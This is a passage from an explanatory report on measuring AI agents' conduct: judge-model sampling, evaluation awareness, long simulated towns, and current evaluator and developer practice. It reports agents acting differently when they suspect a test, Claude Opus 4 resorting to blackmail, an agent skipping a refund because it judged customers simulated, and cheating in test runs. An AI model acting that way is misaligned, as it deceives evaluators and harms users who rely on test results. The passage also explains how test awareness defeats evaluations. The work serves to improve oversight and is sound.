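Checking only the actions that a judge model flags removes false accusations but doesn't reveal what the judge missed. The researcher should also check a random sample of unflagged actions. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 messages as lies, and the records confirm 60 of them. The researcher then checks 500 of the remaining 9,900 and finds five more lies. At that rate, the judge missed about 99 lies and caught only 60 of roughly 159. Using judges from more than one company and hiding which model wrote each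 message also helps. Akkil and colleagues note that their judge, a Gemini model, came from the same family as the agents in the Gemini town.

### When an agent suspects a test

All these measurements assume that the agent would behave the same way outside the test. One way to check whether a model can tell a test from real use is to show it transcripts and ask. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) took 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. A model's score was the chance that it would give a random test a higher estimate than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92. Both people and models found tests of agents easier to recognise than tests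 of chatbots.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The method also measures ability more than habit, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Evaluators measure the habit by counting how often a model writes, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated auditor. This figure is probably a minimum, since a model can treat a situation as a possible test without writing that down.

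Neither number measures whether the suspicion changes what the model does. To investigate this in Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests, then suppressed them. The model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that its good conduct depended partly on recognising the test. Suppressing a pattern may have other effects, so researchers also suppress unrelated patterns and compare the results. A simpler experiment changes the scenario instead of the model, for instance by replacing the company name "Example Corp" with a realistic one in half the runs.

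Evaluation awareness can make a new model look safer than an old one when it isn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30% of its tests, evaluators will measure a misconduct rate of 3.8%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 90% of its tests, they will measure 1.4%. The measured rate falls by almost two-thirds, although the successor is no safer to use.

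Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail less often when it concluded that it was in a test, but Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because its customers were simulated. An evaluator therefore can't correct a measured rate of misbehaviour without knowing how that model responds when it suspects a test.

A longer simulation might be more convincing than a short one. A typical short test presents a secret, a temptation and a deadline within a few pages, but a long one can introduce them days apart, among ordinary business. The agent also sees its actions have lasting consequences. Live news and weather make the setting more plausible.

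But a long simulation gives the agent more opportunities to notice that something is wrong. If an agent has a 1% chance each day of noticing a revealing error, such as a shop that never runs out of stock, it has about a 15% chance of doing so over sixteen days. In a town of ten agents, the chance that at least one notices is 80%, and it can tell the others. They can then remember it, so a single error on the third day can affect the remaining thirteen days. Emergence AI's towns also had obviously artificial features, including a tool for punching people and a currency that kept residents alive.

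Making tests more realistic may not stop agents from suspecting that they are being tested, since agents in the AI Village often assume they are in a simulation even though they work on the real internet. If deployed agents regularly mistake real work for a test, then how they behave when they recognise a test is relevant to deployment. Evaluators would need to measure how often agents believe they are being tested, both in real use and in tests.

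In the eight-condition experiment, the researcher should record suspicion in every run and compare it across conditions. Leaving out the runs in which agents became suspicious could distort the comparison. If scarcity makes agents suspicious, and the most careful agents become suspicious first, the remaining runs with scarcity will contain an unusually careless group. A better check is to return to a saved state from the day before the suspicion appeared, repair the error that caused it, and see whether the agents then behave differently.

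### What evaluators and developers do now

METR's main tests of new models still give one agent one task at a time, though the tasks have become much longer. METR studies conduct partly by looking for cheating in those runs and partly through investigations such as the one at OpenAI, where the evidence came from an incident rather than an experiment. The two methods complement each other because an investigator can find behaviour that no test designer imagined, then save the transcripts as starting points for tests.

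The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, maintains Inspect, an open-source program for evaluating agents. The institute also used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. For longer tasks, it has built simulated computer networks for agents to attack, including one where the attack requires 32 steps. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), its researchers gave agents budgets of 10 million to 100 million tokens, and agents with larger budgets got further. These tests measure capability, but the result also matters for conduct, because an agent that stops at 10 million tokens never reaches the situations that come later.

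Developers are closer to measuring how agents behave over long periods because they have records of real use. OpenAI already uses these records to forecast failures before release and has turned incidents into new evaluations. Anthropic uses automated auditors before releasing models.

Deployment records also show how long agents work in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in its coding tool, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users were more likely than new users to let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. Leaving agents unattended in a town for two weeks was therefore far from typical use at the time, though agents can now work for much longer.

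Monitoring after release covers situations that no simulation would include, but it has no control group unless the developer creates one. For example, a developer that suspects agents forget their instructions in long sessions could repeat the instructions every hour in a randomly chosen half of those sessions, then compare the number of violations in the two halves. This would be a fairly cheap experiment on the effect of time, with real users and no need to build a simulated town. It is suitable only for mild violations that the developer can undo, such as an unapproved refund. For anything as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, even one violation is unacceptable, so evaluators have to rely on simulations.
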